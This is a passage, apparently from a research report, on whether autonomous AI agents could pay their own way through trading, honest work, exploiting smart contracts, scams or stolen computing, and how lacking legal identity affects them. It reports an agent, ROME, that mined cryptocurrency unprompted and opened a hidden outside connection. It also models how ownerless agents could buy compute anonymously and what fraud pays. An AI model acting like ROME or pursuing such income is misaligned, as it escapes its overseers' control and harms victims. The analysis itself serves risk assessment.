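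An agent gains nothing by copying itself into the same market. An agent alone in a market where it could earn $240 a day would keep $216 after spending $24 on inference. Ten copies would share the same $240 and spend all of it on inference. They could even lose money, because they would all try to buy at the same moment and push up the price.

Similarly, 1,544 agents in the memecoin market, nearly half of those active, bought the same token within an hour on March 1. Barton and colleagues also recorded 3,878 occasions on which at least ten agents sold within ten minutes of each other.

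Copies are also likely to fail together. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had ten agents bet in simulated markets and found that they were all right or all wrong much more often than independent forecasters would be. If the correlation between any two agents' mistakes is ρ, a common estimate of the number of independent opinions among N agents is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

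Ten agents whose returns have a correlation of 0.5 spread risk only as well as 1.8 independent agents. Ten copies with separate accounts are therefore about as safe as two agents that make decisions independently.

This evidence is consistent with Sigil Wen's claim that successful agents keep quiet. Alexander Izydorczyk, formerly head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote that none of the AI trading bots he tracks has shown a lasting advantage, according to ThinkAdvisor. But he expects that when such agents start to work, the public won't hear about it for a while. The contests are better evidence of how ordinary agents perform than of how the best private ones do.

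### Starting with $3,000

An agent with $3,000 and an excess return of 10% a year would earn $300 a year, or 82 cents a day. To cover running costs of $1 an hour, it would have to earn 292% a year. It could try to reach that by borrowing, but it would need about 29 times leverage, and a price move of 3.4% against it would then wipe out its capital. Arbitrage is a better prospect because it needs little capital, provided the agent can find price gaps before faster traders do.

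A rich agent may not need to trade. At an interest rate of 4%, $219,000 would pay for inference at $1 an hour indefinitely, ignoring inflation. If the agent traded stocks instead and did as badly as the average in Wang's tests, it would give up about $5,000 a year. The agents on the build or die platform spent only about 17 cents a day, which $1,550 would cover at the same interest rate, though an agent that cheap couldn't do very much.

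Gambling could also get a few agents from $3,000 to $219,000. Fair bets leave an agent's expected wealth unchanged, so its chance of success is at most 3,000/219,000, or about 1.4%. Fees and inference costs would lower that chance. If 1,000 agents tried this, at most about 14 would be likely to succeed, and the rest would go broke. Anyone who saw only the survivors could easily mistake them for skilled traders.

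## Evidence on income from fraud, theft and stolen computing

Most agents in honest business have failed because they lacked customers. Theft doesn't require a willing customer, and Qu and colleagues warned that fraud might therefore pay an agent far better than honest work. Researchers have used simulations to measure how much agents could steal, sometimes along with the cost, and police and blockchain analysts have estimated how much human criminals take in.

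### Scanning smart contracts for flaws

The best cost figures come from research on smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that can hold money. A flaw in a contract can let a stranger withdraw its money, and researchers can safely measure the proceeds on a private copy of the blockchain. In October 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working in a research programme run with Anthropic, had two models scan 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws.

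Both models found the same two flaws, worth $3,694 in total. With GPT-5, the scan cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, leaving a profit of $218. Nearly all of that cost came from scanning contracts where the model found nothing.

Two flaws are too few to give a reliable discovery rate. If scans of this size find two flaws on average, about 41% of them will find one or none, and most of those scans will lose money.

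The profit is also small for the time it covers. The contracts came from six months of launches on one blockchain, so an agent that scanned new ones as they appeared would make about $1.19 a day. It could earn much more by finding a flaw at the right time. The larger of the two flaws was worth about $2,500 in October but would have yielded nearly $19,000 in June. Finding it in June would have raised the average profit to about $91 a day.

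Other people also found both flaws. While Xiao and colleagues were arranging to rescue the money in the first contract, an independent hacker recovered it and returned it to its owners. Four days after the agent found the second flaw, a thief used it to take about $1,000.

### Racing others to the same flaw

Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, worked out how valuable a flaw has to be when an attacker and a defender are both looking for it. Suppose a share ρ of contracts has a flaw worth V, each scan costs c, and the two sides are equally good, so that each wins half the time. The attacker's expected profit per scan is then

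ρV/2 − c

If one contract in 1,000 has a flaw and a scan costs $3, an attacker breaks even when a flaw is worth $6,000. A defender who collects a bounty of 10% of a flaw's value needs flaws worth $60,000 to break even.

By the same formula, one equal rival would turn the 2025 scan's $218 profit into an expected loss of about $1,630. The scan cost $1.22 per contract and found two flaws in 2,849 contracts, so an agent with no rivals would break even at $1,738 per flaw, slightly less than the $1,847 average for the flaws the models found. With one equal rival, it would need $3,476 per flaw.

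A typical flaw may be worth barely enough for an attacker to break even. Gervais and Zhou had six models try to reproduce 36 past thefts, and at least one model succeeded on 26. The successful attempts yielded $9.33 million, or about $359,000 on average, but a single theft accounted for 92% of the total. The median was about $6,300, just above the attacker's break-even value. In Xiao and colleagues' tests on past thefts, two of the 19 flaws also accounted for 92% of the value.

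An agent that depends on rare, large finds needs enough money to keep scanning until it makes one. With $3,000 and a cost of $3 per scan, it could check 1,000 contracts. If one contract in 1,000 had a flaw and a rival exploited half of the flaws first, the agent would have a 39% chance of taking in any money before its own ran out.

Starting late also hurts. Gervais and Zhou compared how long their models took with how long 19 past flaws had stayed open before a thief used them. The best model, OpenAI's o3-pro, had a 47% chance of producing a working attack in time if it started as soon as the flaw appeared, 27% if it started a day later and 21% after a week. (The paper's abstract gives a steeper fall, from 86–89% to 6–21%, because only the second range allows for attempts that fail.)

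### Newer models and cheaper scans

Models have since become much better at this. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, tested Anthropic's models on 12 contracts with thefts that became public after the models' training data ended. Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12, taking $35 million in simulation. The simulated amount taken by successive Claude models had doubled about every three weeks since late 2025.

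That is revenue, though, and is weak evidence of profit. Cheng and colleagues gave the models only contracts with a flaw that somebody had already exploited, so the results leave out the cost of scanning the thousands of sound ones. Each model also had eight tries per contract. The doubling can't continue on this test, because Mythos Preview has already solved every problem in it.

An agent may not need an expensive model. On *CyberChainBench* (2026), another set of tests on past flaws, DeepSeek V4 made a simulated $44.7 million at $0.37 per attack attempt. Claude Opus 4.7 made $45.5 million at $4.45 per attempt, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored far lower than either at $14.92. If DeepSeek V4 did as well on unfamiliar contracts, the cost of scanning would fall by a factor of about 12 for the agent and all its rivals.

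Results on prepared tests may also be too optimistic. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (March 2026) reports that the best agent scored 61% on a curated set of attack tasks, but when five agents each attempted 22 real incidents, none of the 110 attempts produced a complete, profitable attack. Mythos Preview's results two months later suggest that the strongest models have overcome this difficulty, at least when someone directs them to a flawed contract.

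### Defenders have the same models

The tenfold disadvantage that Gervais and Zhou found applies to bounty hunters, who keep only a tenth of the money they save. A contract's owner could lose all of that money and can scan the contract before launch, without racing an attacker. If one contract in 1,000 has a flaw and a $3 scan reliably finds it, scanning is worthwhile for owners whose contracts will hold more than $3,000, which is half the value an attacker needs to break even.

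If owners took this precaution, attackers would be left mainly with neglected contracts. Both flaws found in the 2025 scan were in such contracts. Xiao and colleagues wrote to the developers of the first and got no reply, and they found no way to contact the developer of the second. Neglected contracts tend to hold little money, so an agent that relied on exploiting them would probably earn little.

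Finding a flaw is easier than fixing one without breaking the program. On *CyberChainBench*, the best model's repairs passed 21% of the time overall and 11% of the time on hard cases, where the top models scored above 25% for attacks. But defenders have a head start with new models. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations to secure their software. An agent limited to open-weight models would be searching code that better models had already checked.

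An agent could also earn money by finding and repairing security flaws. *BountyBench* (2025) compared agents' token costs with the rewards attached to 40 real software flaws. Agents that looked for flaws without a hint earned very little. One running o3 at high effort spent $368 and found nothing that paid, while one running DeepSeek-R1 made a profit of about $10. Repairing known flaws looked much more profitable, as another agent spent $298 on repairs worth $3,216. But these earnings are notional, and an unknown agent would still have to persuade a company to accept its repair and pay for it.

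### Cheap conversation makes more victims worth pursuing

Scams have a similar problem to scanning, because most of the effort goes on people who never pay. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treated these people as the scammer's false positives. Suppose a share d of the population would eventually pay, each of them brings a net gain of G, and each conversation with somebody who backs out costs C. Pursuing everybody is profitable only if

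d > C/(G + C)

If a scam's net gain from each person who pays (G) is $2,000 and each failed conversation takes $100 of somebody's time, one person in 21 has to pay for the scam to break even. If a failed conversation costs $1, about one in 2,000 is enough.

Herley argues that scammers can make more money by pursuing only the likeliest victims. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a conversation that takes up the scammer's time. An absurd story puts off sceptical people, who would have wasted that time, and leaves the most gullible.

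Herley's model can show how cheaper conversation affects scams. The table assumes a population of one million and a gain of $2,000 per victim. It also assumes that, given a random person who would pay and a random person who wouldn't, the scammer picks the one who would pay 90% of the time. In each row, the scammer pursues the number of people that maximizes profit.

| People who would pay | Cost of a failed conversation | People pursued | Victims | Profit |
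|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100 | 8 | 0.6 | $440 |
| 100 | $1 | 36,400 | 51 | $65,000 |
| 10 | $1 | 1,090 | 1 | $1,000 |

When conversation becomes 100 times cheaper, a scammer's profit rises about 150-fold, because the scammer can afford to pursue doubtful prospects and no longer needs such an absurd story. This is the clearest way AI changes the economics of fraud, and a self-funding agent would benefit as much as a gang would.

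In the last row, warnings and bank checks stop nine out of ten payments, and profit falls by 98% because the remaining victims are both fewer and harder to identify. Competing scammers could have a similar effect, because people grow warier as they receive more fraudulent messages. Herley also suggested wasting scammers' effort with decoys who seem willing to pay, and language models make decoys cheap to run too.

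*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reports an early experiment comparing phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a link, made with and without AI. Generating an email with AI cost about a cent, while a human expert needed half an hour. The study estimated that ordinary mass phishing always paid worse than an average job and that fully automated AI phishing was always the most profitable. These estimates leave out the work of turning a click into money, so they are probably too high.

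That experiment predates agents that can hold a long conversation on their own. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* explains that investment and romance scams used to need trained staff who could talk to a victim for weeks in the victim's own language. This limited how many people a gang could target at once, and AI has removed much of that limit.

### Do AI-assisted scams earn more?

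*Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (Burns Koven, January 2026) gave the US Senate estimates from Chainalysis, where Burns Koven heads cyber threat intelligence. The firm had traced at least $14 billion in payments to cryptocurrency scams in 2025 and expected the total for the year to pass $17 billion. It also compared scams that had visibly paid AI suppliers with those that hadn't.

| | Payments to AI suppliers | No such payments |
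|---|---|---|
| Average total revenue | $3.2 million | $719,000 |
| Median revenue per day | $4,838 | $518 |
| Average payments received per day | 35.1 | 3.89 |

The AI-linked scams received about nine times as many payments per day, and their median daily revenue was also about nine times as high. So they seem to have reached more people without taking much more from each, as Herley's model predicts.

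But the comparison doesn't prove that AI caused the difference, because large, well-organised scams are more likely to buy AI tools. Other figures in the testimony show how strong this kind of selection can be. Scams that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times as effective in dollar terms as ordinary ones, and those that used bought-in phishing kits were 688 times as effective. Buying a kit is unlikely to raise a small scammer's income that much on its own.

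Even the lower figure in the table is high compared with an agent's running costs. An agent that spent $149 a day on inference could break even on $518 of daily revenue if it kept 29% of it. One that spent $24 a day would need to keep only 5%. The agents on the build or die platform took in about $1.02 in total over 37 days of honest work.

These are the most favourable income figures for a self-funding agent in the evidence so far, but they cover only scams that succeeded well enough for Chainalysis to identify them. A scam that never received a payment leaves no record on the blockchain, so the median for all attempts could be far lower, possibly zero.

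### Why large totals say little about a newcomer

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts $20.9 billion in losses from internet crime, based on just over a million complaints. Business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a supplier or colleague to redirect a payment, accounted for $3.05 billion across 24,768 complaints, or about $123,000 each. One payment of that size would pay for more than two years of inference at $149 a day.

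Few of these losses have a known link to AI. The FBI recorded 22,364 AI-related complaints, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the total. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* puts the AI-related part of business email compromise at a little over $30 million, about 1% of that crime's losses. The FBI thinks the true figures could be higher, since victims often can't tell that a scammer used AI. The $893 million also includes losses from crimes in which people used AI as a tool, so it doesn't measure what autonomous agents stole.

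Criminals also keep less than victims lose. In 3,900 cases in 2025, the FBI asked banks to stop payments worth $1.16 billion, and the banks froze $679 million, or 58%. In one case, a home buyer sent $1.3 million to an account that criminals had chosen. The account belonged to another scam victim, whom the criminals had told to forward $1 million to Hong Kong. The bank froze the account. The next month, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account, but the bank recognised the fraud and the city's bank recalled the payment.

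The FBI's success rate covers only the cases it pursued, usually ones reported quickly, so criminals presumably keep a larger share of the money from most thefts than that rate suggests. But a single freeze could cause a new agent with one bank account and no reserves to fail, while a gang can spread its money over many accounts.

Intermediaries take a share of scammers' income. Scammers buy lists of targets, social media accounts, web hosting and software from specialised suppliers, and pay others to launder the proceeds, according to Burns Koven. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports that Chinese-language laundering networks handled $16.1 billion in illicit cryptocurrency in 2025. An agent would have to pay to move illegal money before it could buy computing with it.

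A few large operations also take much of the income. At the median of $518 a day, a scam would need almost four years to reach the average total of $719,000, so some scams must earn far more than that. The FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, to organised groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour. A lone agent would compete for the same victims against groups that have established suppliers and laundering channels and can use the same models.

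### Computing that somebody else pays for

An agent that steals computing pays almost nothing for inference, so even a tiny income could keep it running. But the computing it can get from ordinary household devices is worth very little. At Haiku 5.5's list price of $0.50 per million output tokens, a day's output from all 15 TV boxes in Anthropic's experiment would cost about two cents.

Hijacking more devices doesn't help much. If H100 chips rent for $2 an hour, a botnet of two million devices with the combined power of 40 H100s would provide computing worth $1,920 a day, or about a tenth of a cent per device.

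The agent also has to pay for the inference it uses to hijack machines, unless its model already runs on stolen ones. In a hypothetical case where a hijacked machine earned five cents a day mining cryptocurrency and its owner noticed after 30 days, it would bring in $1.50. At $6.22 an hour, the agent would lose money if it spent more than about 14 minutes hijacking each machine.

Chips in a data centre are worth far more, and their owners watch them more closely. For example, Axios reported in March 2026 that ROME, an agent being trained by an Alibaba-affiliated team, tried to mine cryptocurrency without any instruction to do so and opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. This set off the company's security alarms, and the researchers tightened the agent's restrictions and changed its training.

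The incident is good evidence that an agent can start diverting computing to a money-making activity that nobody asked for. That matters for safety because a self-funding agent might not need a human to give it the idea. The incident provides no evidence about profit, because there is no reported income from the mining and ROME's developers were paying for the chips, electricity and model.

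## Evidence on the cost of having no legal identity

An agent that makes an honest sale still has to collect the money and spend it on computing. Most steps in that process require a legal person, meaning a human or a registered organisation that can sign contracts, owe tax and be sued. An agent with no owner is neither. It could work through a shell company, but *The Agent Economy* points out that it would then depend on the company's human directors.

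### From the client's card to the computing bill

Suppose a client on Upwork wants to pay an ownerless agent $200, the median price of a Remote Labor Index project. The agent needs an account to accept the job. Upwork's terms let it check a user's identity at registration and periodically afterwards, using databases or government documents, according to *Identity and Location Verification* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. Upwork could therefore reject the agent at registration, or close its account after it had built up a good record.

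The agent also has to agree to a contract. In July 2026 Upwork began letting invited users connect AI agents to their accounts, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) for Upwork. These agents can search for jobs and draft proposals. Their messages must carry a label, and the user is responsible for everything they do. Only the user can sign a contract or move money, so an ownerless agent has no user to sign for it.

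Tax withholding becomes a problem once an agent has regular clients. A US business that hires a contractor normally asks for a taxpayer number. If the contractor has none, the business generally has to withhold 24% of its payments once they reach $2,000 in a year. One $200 job is far below that threshold, but payments from a regular client would soon reach it. The agent couldn't claim the withheld money back without a taxpayer number.

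Banks and card processors have to know who their customers are, so the agent needs a human to receive the $200. If the human passes the money on as cryptocurrency, they will usually buy the cryptocurrency on an exchange, and large exchanges check identity too. Ordinary cloud companies ask for a payment card. Akamai, for example, gives new customers instant access and $100 of credit, but it requires a valid payment method and excludes graphics chips.

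A human who lends an agent these accounts can charge a lot, because the agent has few alternatives and can't sue if the human keeps the money. The human also takes on the blame for whatever the agent does. This service appears to have no published rates.

### What agents say stopped them

In September 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier published two emails from senders who described themselves as AI agents (*AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*). One sender said it had a server, a wallet holding $4.75 and 24 hours to raise the balance to $10. Its rules barred it from borrowing its operator's identity, defeating identity checks or claiming to be human.

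In 20 hours, the agent never got far enough to face an identity check. Captchas blocked it from several sites, GitHub refused connections from its data centre, and a forum deleted a post because the account was less than seven days old. Stripe, PayPal and Upwork would have taken two days to pay out, which was after its deadline. With a longer deadline, the agent could have waited for the money, but it would then probably have had to prove its identity.

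The agent also tried a job market built for AI agents. The market required no identification and accepted a cryptographic key that the agent had generated 30 seconds earlier. But the advertised rewards were about twice the money held in escrow, and the only task that would pay in time required a stake of $13.27, which the agent couldn't afford, for a chance at $10.50.

Kristy AI (2026), another self-described agent, gave a different account in *The Digital Identity Problem for Autonomous AI Agents*. It wrote that it could sometimes get a verified email address, but that requirements for phone checks, government ID and bank accounts kept it from earning its target of $100. In August 2026 the payments writer Patrick McKenzie also wrote about an email from a self-described agent that had trouble getting paid.

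Nobody has confirmed that agents wrote any of these messages on their own. When a reader asked Schneier whether a person might be behind the emails, he replied "Possibly", though he thought both read like AI. The barriers themselves are easier to believe. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that models tested on self-replication could start cloud servers but struggled in particular with identity verification.

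The business trials show how agents perform when a human removes these barriers, since Bottleneck Labs and Andon Labs supplied bank and Stripe accounts. The Running Unattended agent also had a prepaid card from its owner and could take payments through Stripe. Julien Danjou's *An AI Agent Emailed Me* describes a sales email from an agent whose operator had given it a small budget. He found the exchange more useful than most human sales emails, but after a week the agent had no customers.

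Most of these agents earned nothing, even though they had the accounts that an ownerless agent lacks. Legal identity is therefore not enough to make an agent profitable, and the lack of it can't be the main reason agents have failed so far. Legal identity would matter more for an agent that had found something people wanted to buy.

### Paying with a key

A cryptocurrency wallet avoids many of these checks, because anyone who holds its key can spend the money in it. An agent can generate a key instantly without giving a name.

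Lohe, Ridgely and Papper, in *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*, a post for the internet company Cloudflare, describe the steps of an x402 payment:

1. A program asks a server for something, such as a file or a model's answer.
2. The server replies with the price, the currency it accepts and an address to pay.
3. The program pays and repeats its request with proof of payment.
4. A service called a facilitator verifies the payment, and the server sends what the program asked for.

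The buyer doesn't need an account with the seller. Payments in stablecoins, which are digital currencies tied to the dollar, can settle in under a second, and the buyer can't reverse them through a card company.

Coinbase's payment facilitator is much cheaper than a card for tiny payments. *The Agent Economy* notes that card processors charge a minimum of about 30 cents plus a percentage, which rules out a one-cent sale. The facilitator handles 1,000 transactions a month for free and then charges a tenth of a cent each. That is still 10% of a one-cent payment, but a seller can reduce it by settling many payments together.

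The facilitator brings back some of the checks. Coinbase screens payments and declines those involving sanctioned or high-risk addresses, and a seller needs an API key, which comes with a Coinbase developer account. CryptoSlate notes that x402 is neutral but that the companies running facilitators will face political pressure. A seller can verify and settle payments itself, but then it has to do the technical work and pay the network fees.

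### Buying computing without an identity

In late 2026 an agent with digital dollars can buy model calls quite easily. OpenRouter, a company that resells access to hundreds of models, accepts the stablecoin USDC. It charges the model provider's token prices plus a fee for buying credit, which is 5% with crypto and 5.5% by card. The example hour on Fable 5.2 that costs $6.22 at list prices would cost $6.53 with the crypto fee.

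OpenRouter requires an account, and since August 31 users have had to be at least 18 (ConductAtlas, *Change record*, 2026). An agent could hardly agree to that honestly. But in June the terms relied on users to state their own age and described no way of checking it, according to ConductAtlas. Customers who pay in crypto must also confirm that the money doesn't come from crime (ConductAtlas, *Cryptocurrency Payment Terms*).

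These checks could become stricter. Contrary Research says Stripe reportedly agreed in August to buy OpenRouter for more than $7 billion, and a payments company may want to know more about its customers. Model providers can already report abusive accounts to OpenRouter.

BlockRun, a smaller reseller, asks for even less. It sells access to more than 80 models through x402, and a signature from the buyer's wallet replaces an account. In January it advertised no markup during its trial period, according to a listing by Circle, which issues USDC. Someone, presumably BlockRun, still has to hold accounts with the companies that run the models. If a provider cut BlockRun off, its customers would lose access too.

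An agent can also rent chips without giving a name. Akash, a marketplace for computing, lets customers log in with a crypto wallet and pay in USDC, and advertises that they need no approval. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) puts Akash's average price for an H100 chip at $2.73 an hour in early November. RunPod charged $1.99 to $2.89 in September, Lambda $3.29 to $3.99 and Amazon $6.88. Akash published this comparison, so it had a reason to choose rivals that made its price look low, but an agent with no identity doesn't seem to pay much extra for chips.

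Akash charges more than the $2 per chip per hour used in earlier examples, which raises the cost of a 13-chip server from $624 to $852 a day.

### Does the necessary infrastructure already exist?

In Bankless' *Haseeb Quereshi* (2026), a March interview, crypto investor Haseeb Qureshi argues that crypto hardly needs to change for agents to use it. Models handle text and code much better than screens and buttons, he says, and early crypto software worked entirely through typed commands. He also thinks smart contracts suit agents better than legal ones, because an agent can work out in advance exactly what a program will do, while the outcome of a lawsuit depends partly on the judge and jury. He expects card companies to respond to agents' mistaken purchases by demanding proof that a human approved each purchase.

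Qureshi is mostly right about spending. An agent that already has digital dollars can buy inference and rent chips at close to ordinary prices. Qu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and cite OpenRouter as an example. But the infrastructure for earning is much weaker, because most clients keep their money in banks and expect to pay by card and be able to recover their payment.

Smart contracts haven't replaced legal ones, even within crypto. Qureshi says his investment firm also signs a legal contract when it buys tokens through a smart contract, in case something goes wrong. A client who wants the same protection when hiring an AI agent needs somebody to sign the legal contract on the agent's behalf.

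Qureshi doubts that anyone would hire an ordinary agent, since the client could buy the same model directly. He thinks agents' main advantage over people is in crime, because nobody can jail an agent. But being impossible to jail also makes it harder for agents to sell honest work, because a client who can't punish a cheat has to be more careful about whom to pay.

### What distrust costs

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed how a market can fail when buyers can't tell good sellers from bad ones. Buyers offer a price that reflects the average quality. Good sellers with high costs leave, which lowers the average, and buyers then offer less.

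Suppose a finished job is worth $200 to a client, and an honest agent finishes it 80% of the time. A client who knew this would pay up to $160 in advance. If the client thinks half of unknown sellers are swindlers who deliver nothing, the client will pay at most $80.

Agents can survive in such a market better than people can. If an attempt costs $16, an honest agent can stay in business until only one seller in ten is honest and the price has fallen to $16. A human who needs $100 for the same work would have left by the time the price fell to $80. But if each order also takes up $20 of the client's time, at least 23% of sellers must be honest for a sale to be worthwhile. Dishonest agents are also cheap to run, so the honest share could easily fall below 23%.

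Repeat business gives a seller a reason to be honest. Suppose a client pays a price p in advance for work that costs c, and an honest seller has a chance δ of getting another job like it. An honest seller earns (p − c)/(1 − δ) on average over time, while a cheat collects p once and never gets another job. Honesty pays only if

p ≥ c/δ

If a job costs $16 to do, the price has to be at least $17.78 when the chance of another job is 90%, but at least $80 when it is 20%. An agent that could be shut down any day has a low chance of another job, so clients have reason to distrust it if it charges very little. Cutting prices to win its first customers may therefore backfire.

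Free wallets weaken this incentive, because a cheat can escape a bad reputation by starting again under a new key. In 2001 Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed that when new identities are free, buyers have good reason to treat every newcomer badly, even the honest ones. An agent would have to accept poor terms until it had built up a record.

An experiment on eBay suggests the cost of having no legal identity can be modest. Resnick and colleagues (2006) had an established seller offer matching sets of old postcards under his own name and under new identities. Buyers were willing to pay about 8% more when they knew his record. An anonymous agent would probably face a larger discount, because eBay could deal with complaints and a buyer can judge a postcard more easily than a promise to do work.

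The cost of having no legal identity may grow further as more competing sellers verify theirs, because an unverified seller then looks more suspicious. Upwork reports that the number of identity-verified freelancers on its marketplace rose 22% in 2025, after it introduced voluntary verification.

An agent can reduce distrust by using escrow, in which a third party holds the client's money until the work is done. *The Agent Economy* describes a smart contract that holds the money and releases it when the agent submits proof that it has finished. This works if a program can check the proof, as with a calculation, but a person has to judge whether a logo looks good. KlawWork, a small site where agents hire people, charges agents 5% for completed jobs, holds the payment in escrow and has humans review disputes.

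### One $200 job by two routes

The table compares a registered firm with an ownerless agent doing the same job with the same model. The firm accepts a card at a common US rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents. Inference costs $16 per finished job, as it did with GPT-5.5 on Agents' Last Exam, and the agent also pays OpenRouter's 5% crypto fee. The escrow fee is KlawWork's 5%, and the new-seller discount comes from the eBay experiment. The human's 20% share and the 50% discount are invented.

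| Route | Client pays | Fees on the sale | Inference | Seller keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered firm, paid by card | $200 | $6.10 | $16.00 | $177.90 |
| Agent, paid through escrow | $200 | $10.00 | $16.80 | $173.20 |
| Agent, new-seller discount | $185 | under 1 cent | $16.80 | $168.20 |
| Agent, human takes 20% | $200 | $46.10 | $16.80 | $137.10 |
| Agent, 50% discount for distrust | $100 | under 1 cent | $16.80 | $83.20 |

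Payment fees make little difference, since with escrow the agent keeps only $4.70 less than the firm before tax. A US company owes 21% federal tax on its profit, which would leave the firm with about $141. An agent that nobody can identify might not pay this tax, so it could keep more than the firm.

Distrust costs the agent far more than fees do. At a 50% discount, the agent keeps less than half as much as the firm. In the first break-even example, halving the $10 price would raise the break-even success rate from 24% to 48%.

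The largest cost may be lost sales. If running around the clock costs another $24 a day, or $720 a month, the firm and the agent with escrow both need five of these jobs a month to break even. Suppose the firm gets 20 jobs a month, and one client in 20 would pay an anonymous seller in crypto. The firm would then make about $2,800 a month before tax, while the agent would get one job and lose nearly $550.

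The disadvantage of having no legal identity mostly disappears when an agent sells services to other programs for a few cents. The buyer risks very little, a card payment would cost more than the service, and x402 already handles such sales. But sellers of these services have taken in very little money so far.

### New rules on stablecoins and agents

The GENIUS Act, which became US law in July 2025 and takes effect by January 2027, could both help and hurt an ownerless agent. It requires companies that issue stablecoins to back them fully with safe assets such as cash and short-term government debt. That should encourage more firms to pay with and accept them, which would give the agent more potential customers and suppliers. But issuers must also follow rules against money laundering and be able to freeze coins when a lawful order requires it. Qu and colleagues point out that nobody can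 disable a wallet on the blockchain itself, but an issuer that froze the wallet's stablecoins would stop the agent from spending them.

European rules make it harder to pay an agent. Since the end of 2024, crypto exchanges in the EU have had to collect the names of the sender and the recipient of a transfer, so a client who pays an agent from an exchange account has to name somebody as the recipient.

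Websites may also start requiring agents to identify who they work for. *KYAPay Profile* (2026), a draft internet standard from March, proposes digital tokens that verify the identity of both an agent and the human behind it. Lohe and colleagues say sellers using Cloudflare's payment service will be able to require agents to authenticate themselves. If many sites adopted such checks, agents with owners would face fewer captchas and blocks, and an ownerless agent would stand out more.

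Humanode's *WURK integrates Agentlink* (2026) describes a service through which agents hire people for small tasks. The service gives one free order to each agent that can show a link to a verified, unique human. It limits the offer this way because it expects that free credit for every agent would attract spam.

*Registration of Owner-Less Agents as Economic Principals* (Morrison, 2026) proposes giving ownerless agents their own identity through a public register, which an agent could pay to join without any person or organisation behind it. Registered agents could then earn money when others looked up their records. The proposal is one author's draft, and a client who looked up such an agent would still have nobody to sue.

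## Economic theory: would competition remove the profit?

If an agent finds a job that pays more than it costs, someone else can set up another agent to do the same job. Economists call this free entry. Newcomers win customers by charging less, and they keep arriving until the price falls to roughly the cost of doing the work, which for an agent is mostly computing.

Suppose, as an invented example, that agents check spreadsheets for errors. Each agent costs $24 a day to run and can do 12 jobs a day, so a job costs $2. Nobody buys at $12 a job, and each $1 cut in the price brings in another 100 jobs a day. The table shows the price at which all the agents stay fully busy.

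| Agents | Price per job | Daily profit per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11.88 | $118.56 |
| 25 | $9.00 | $84.00 |
| 50 | $6.00 | $48.00 |
| 75 | $3.00 | $12.00 |
| 83 | $2.04 | $0.48 |
| 84 | $1.92 | −$0.96 |

Entry stops at 83 agents. If the running cost then halved to $12 a day, each agent would make a profit of about $12 a day until eight more agents entered and pushed the price down to $1.08. Cheaper inference therefore helps an agent much less if its rivals get it too.

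### Malthus and copyable minds

In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that when wages rise above what people need to live, the population grows until wages fall back. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson applied this idea to hypothetical software copies of human brains, which he called uploads. A copy of a contract lawyer needs no childhood or law school, so the number of lawyers could grow as fast as factories could build computers.

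Hanson pointed out that pay would fall even if most uploads refused to be copied. If even a few uploaded contract lawyers kept copying themselves for as long as the pay covered a copy's living costs, the wage for all contract lawyers would soon be close to the lowest that any of those few would accept. His later book *The Age of Em* describes a society of such copies, most of whom work nearly all the time for near-subsistence wages.

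Hanson gave Gizmodo a more exact version. Pay for each type of job would fall to the cost of renting the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus any extra needed to get two workers to compete. Suppose an agent spends $3,000 learning a trade, then works for 300 days and uses $24 of computing a day. It has to earn $34 a day to cover its costs. If 100 copies share what it learned, each has to earn only $24.10 a day.

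AI agents fit this theory better than uploads in one way, because they don't need leisure or a decent standard of living. Hanson suggested that a family of uploads might limit its copying to keep pay up, but a self-funding agent can't do that if anybody can rent the model it runs on.

### Pay tied to the price of computing

Recent economic models reach similar conclusions about AI labour. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do any job if they have enough computing power. In the long run,

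highest possible wage = A × α

where α is the amount of computing needed to do the worker's job and A is the value of what one unit of computing could produce elsewhere. Nobody would pay a worker more than this, because a computer could do the job for less.

The formula uses the value of computing to other users, which may be far more than the cost of making and running a chip. If demand for AI grows faster than the supply of chips, an agent's costs will rise along with the price of its work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds that physical work may need so much computing that people keep doing it for a long time. In that case, an agent that ran a café would still have to pay baristas.

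In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect the price of any work that can be measured to fall towards the cost of computing. Profits would move to checking work, proving where it came from and insuring customers against bad results. An agent with no legal identity would find it hard to sell any of these services, especially insurance.

### Zero profit and a loss

An agent could keep running at zero profit. When economists say that competition removes profit, they mean that sellers' income just covers their costs, including what the owner's time and money could have earned elsewhere. A self-funding agent in that position meets the break-even condition that Qu and colleagues set out. It can pay for its computing but can't afford to grow.

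It could still go broke through bad luck. Suppose it spends $24 a day, earns either nothing or $48 each day with equal chance, and starts with 30 days of costs in reserve. It would break even on average, but it would have about a 12% chance of going broke within a year and a 62% chance within ten years.

A greater danger is that its rivals have lower costs. Firms can run the same models, and they have bank accounts, a reputation and sometimes volume discounts. Let F be a firm's full cost per job and C the agent's. Customers pay the agent a share d less because they don't trust it, and payment or escrow fees take a share f of what it charges. If competition between firms pushes the market price down to F, the agent loses money on every job when

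F × (1 − d) × (1 − f) < C
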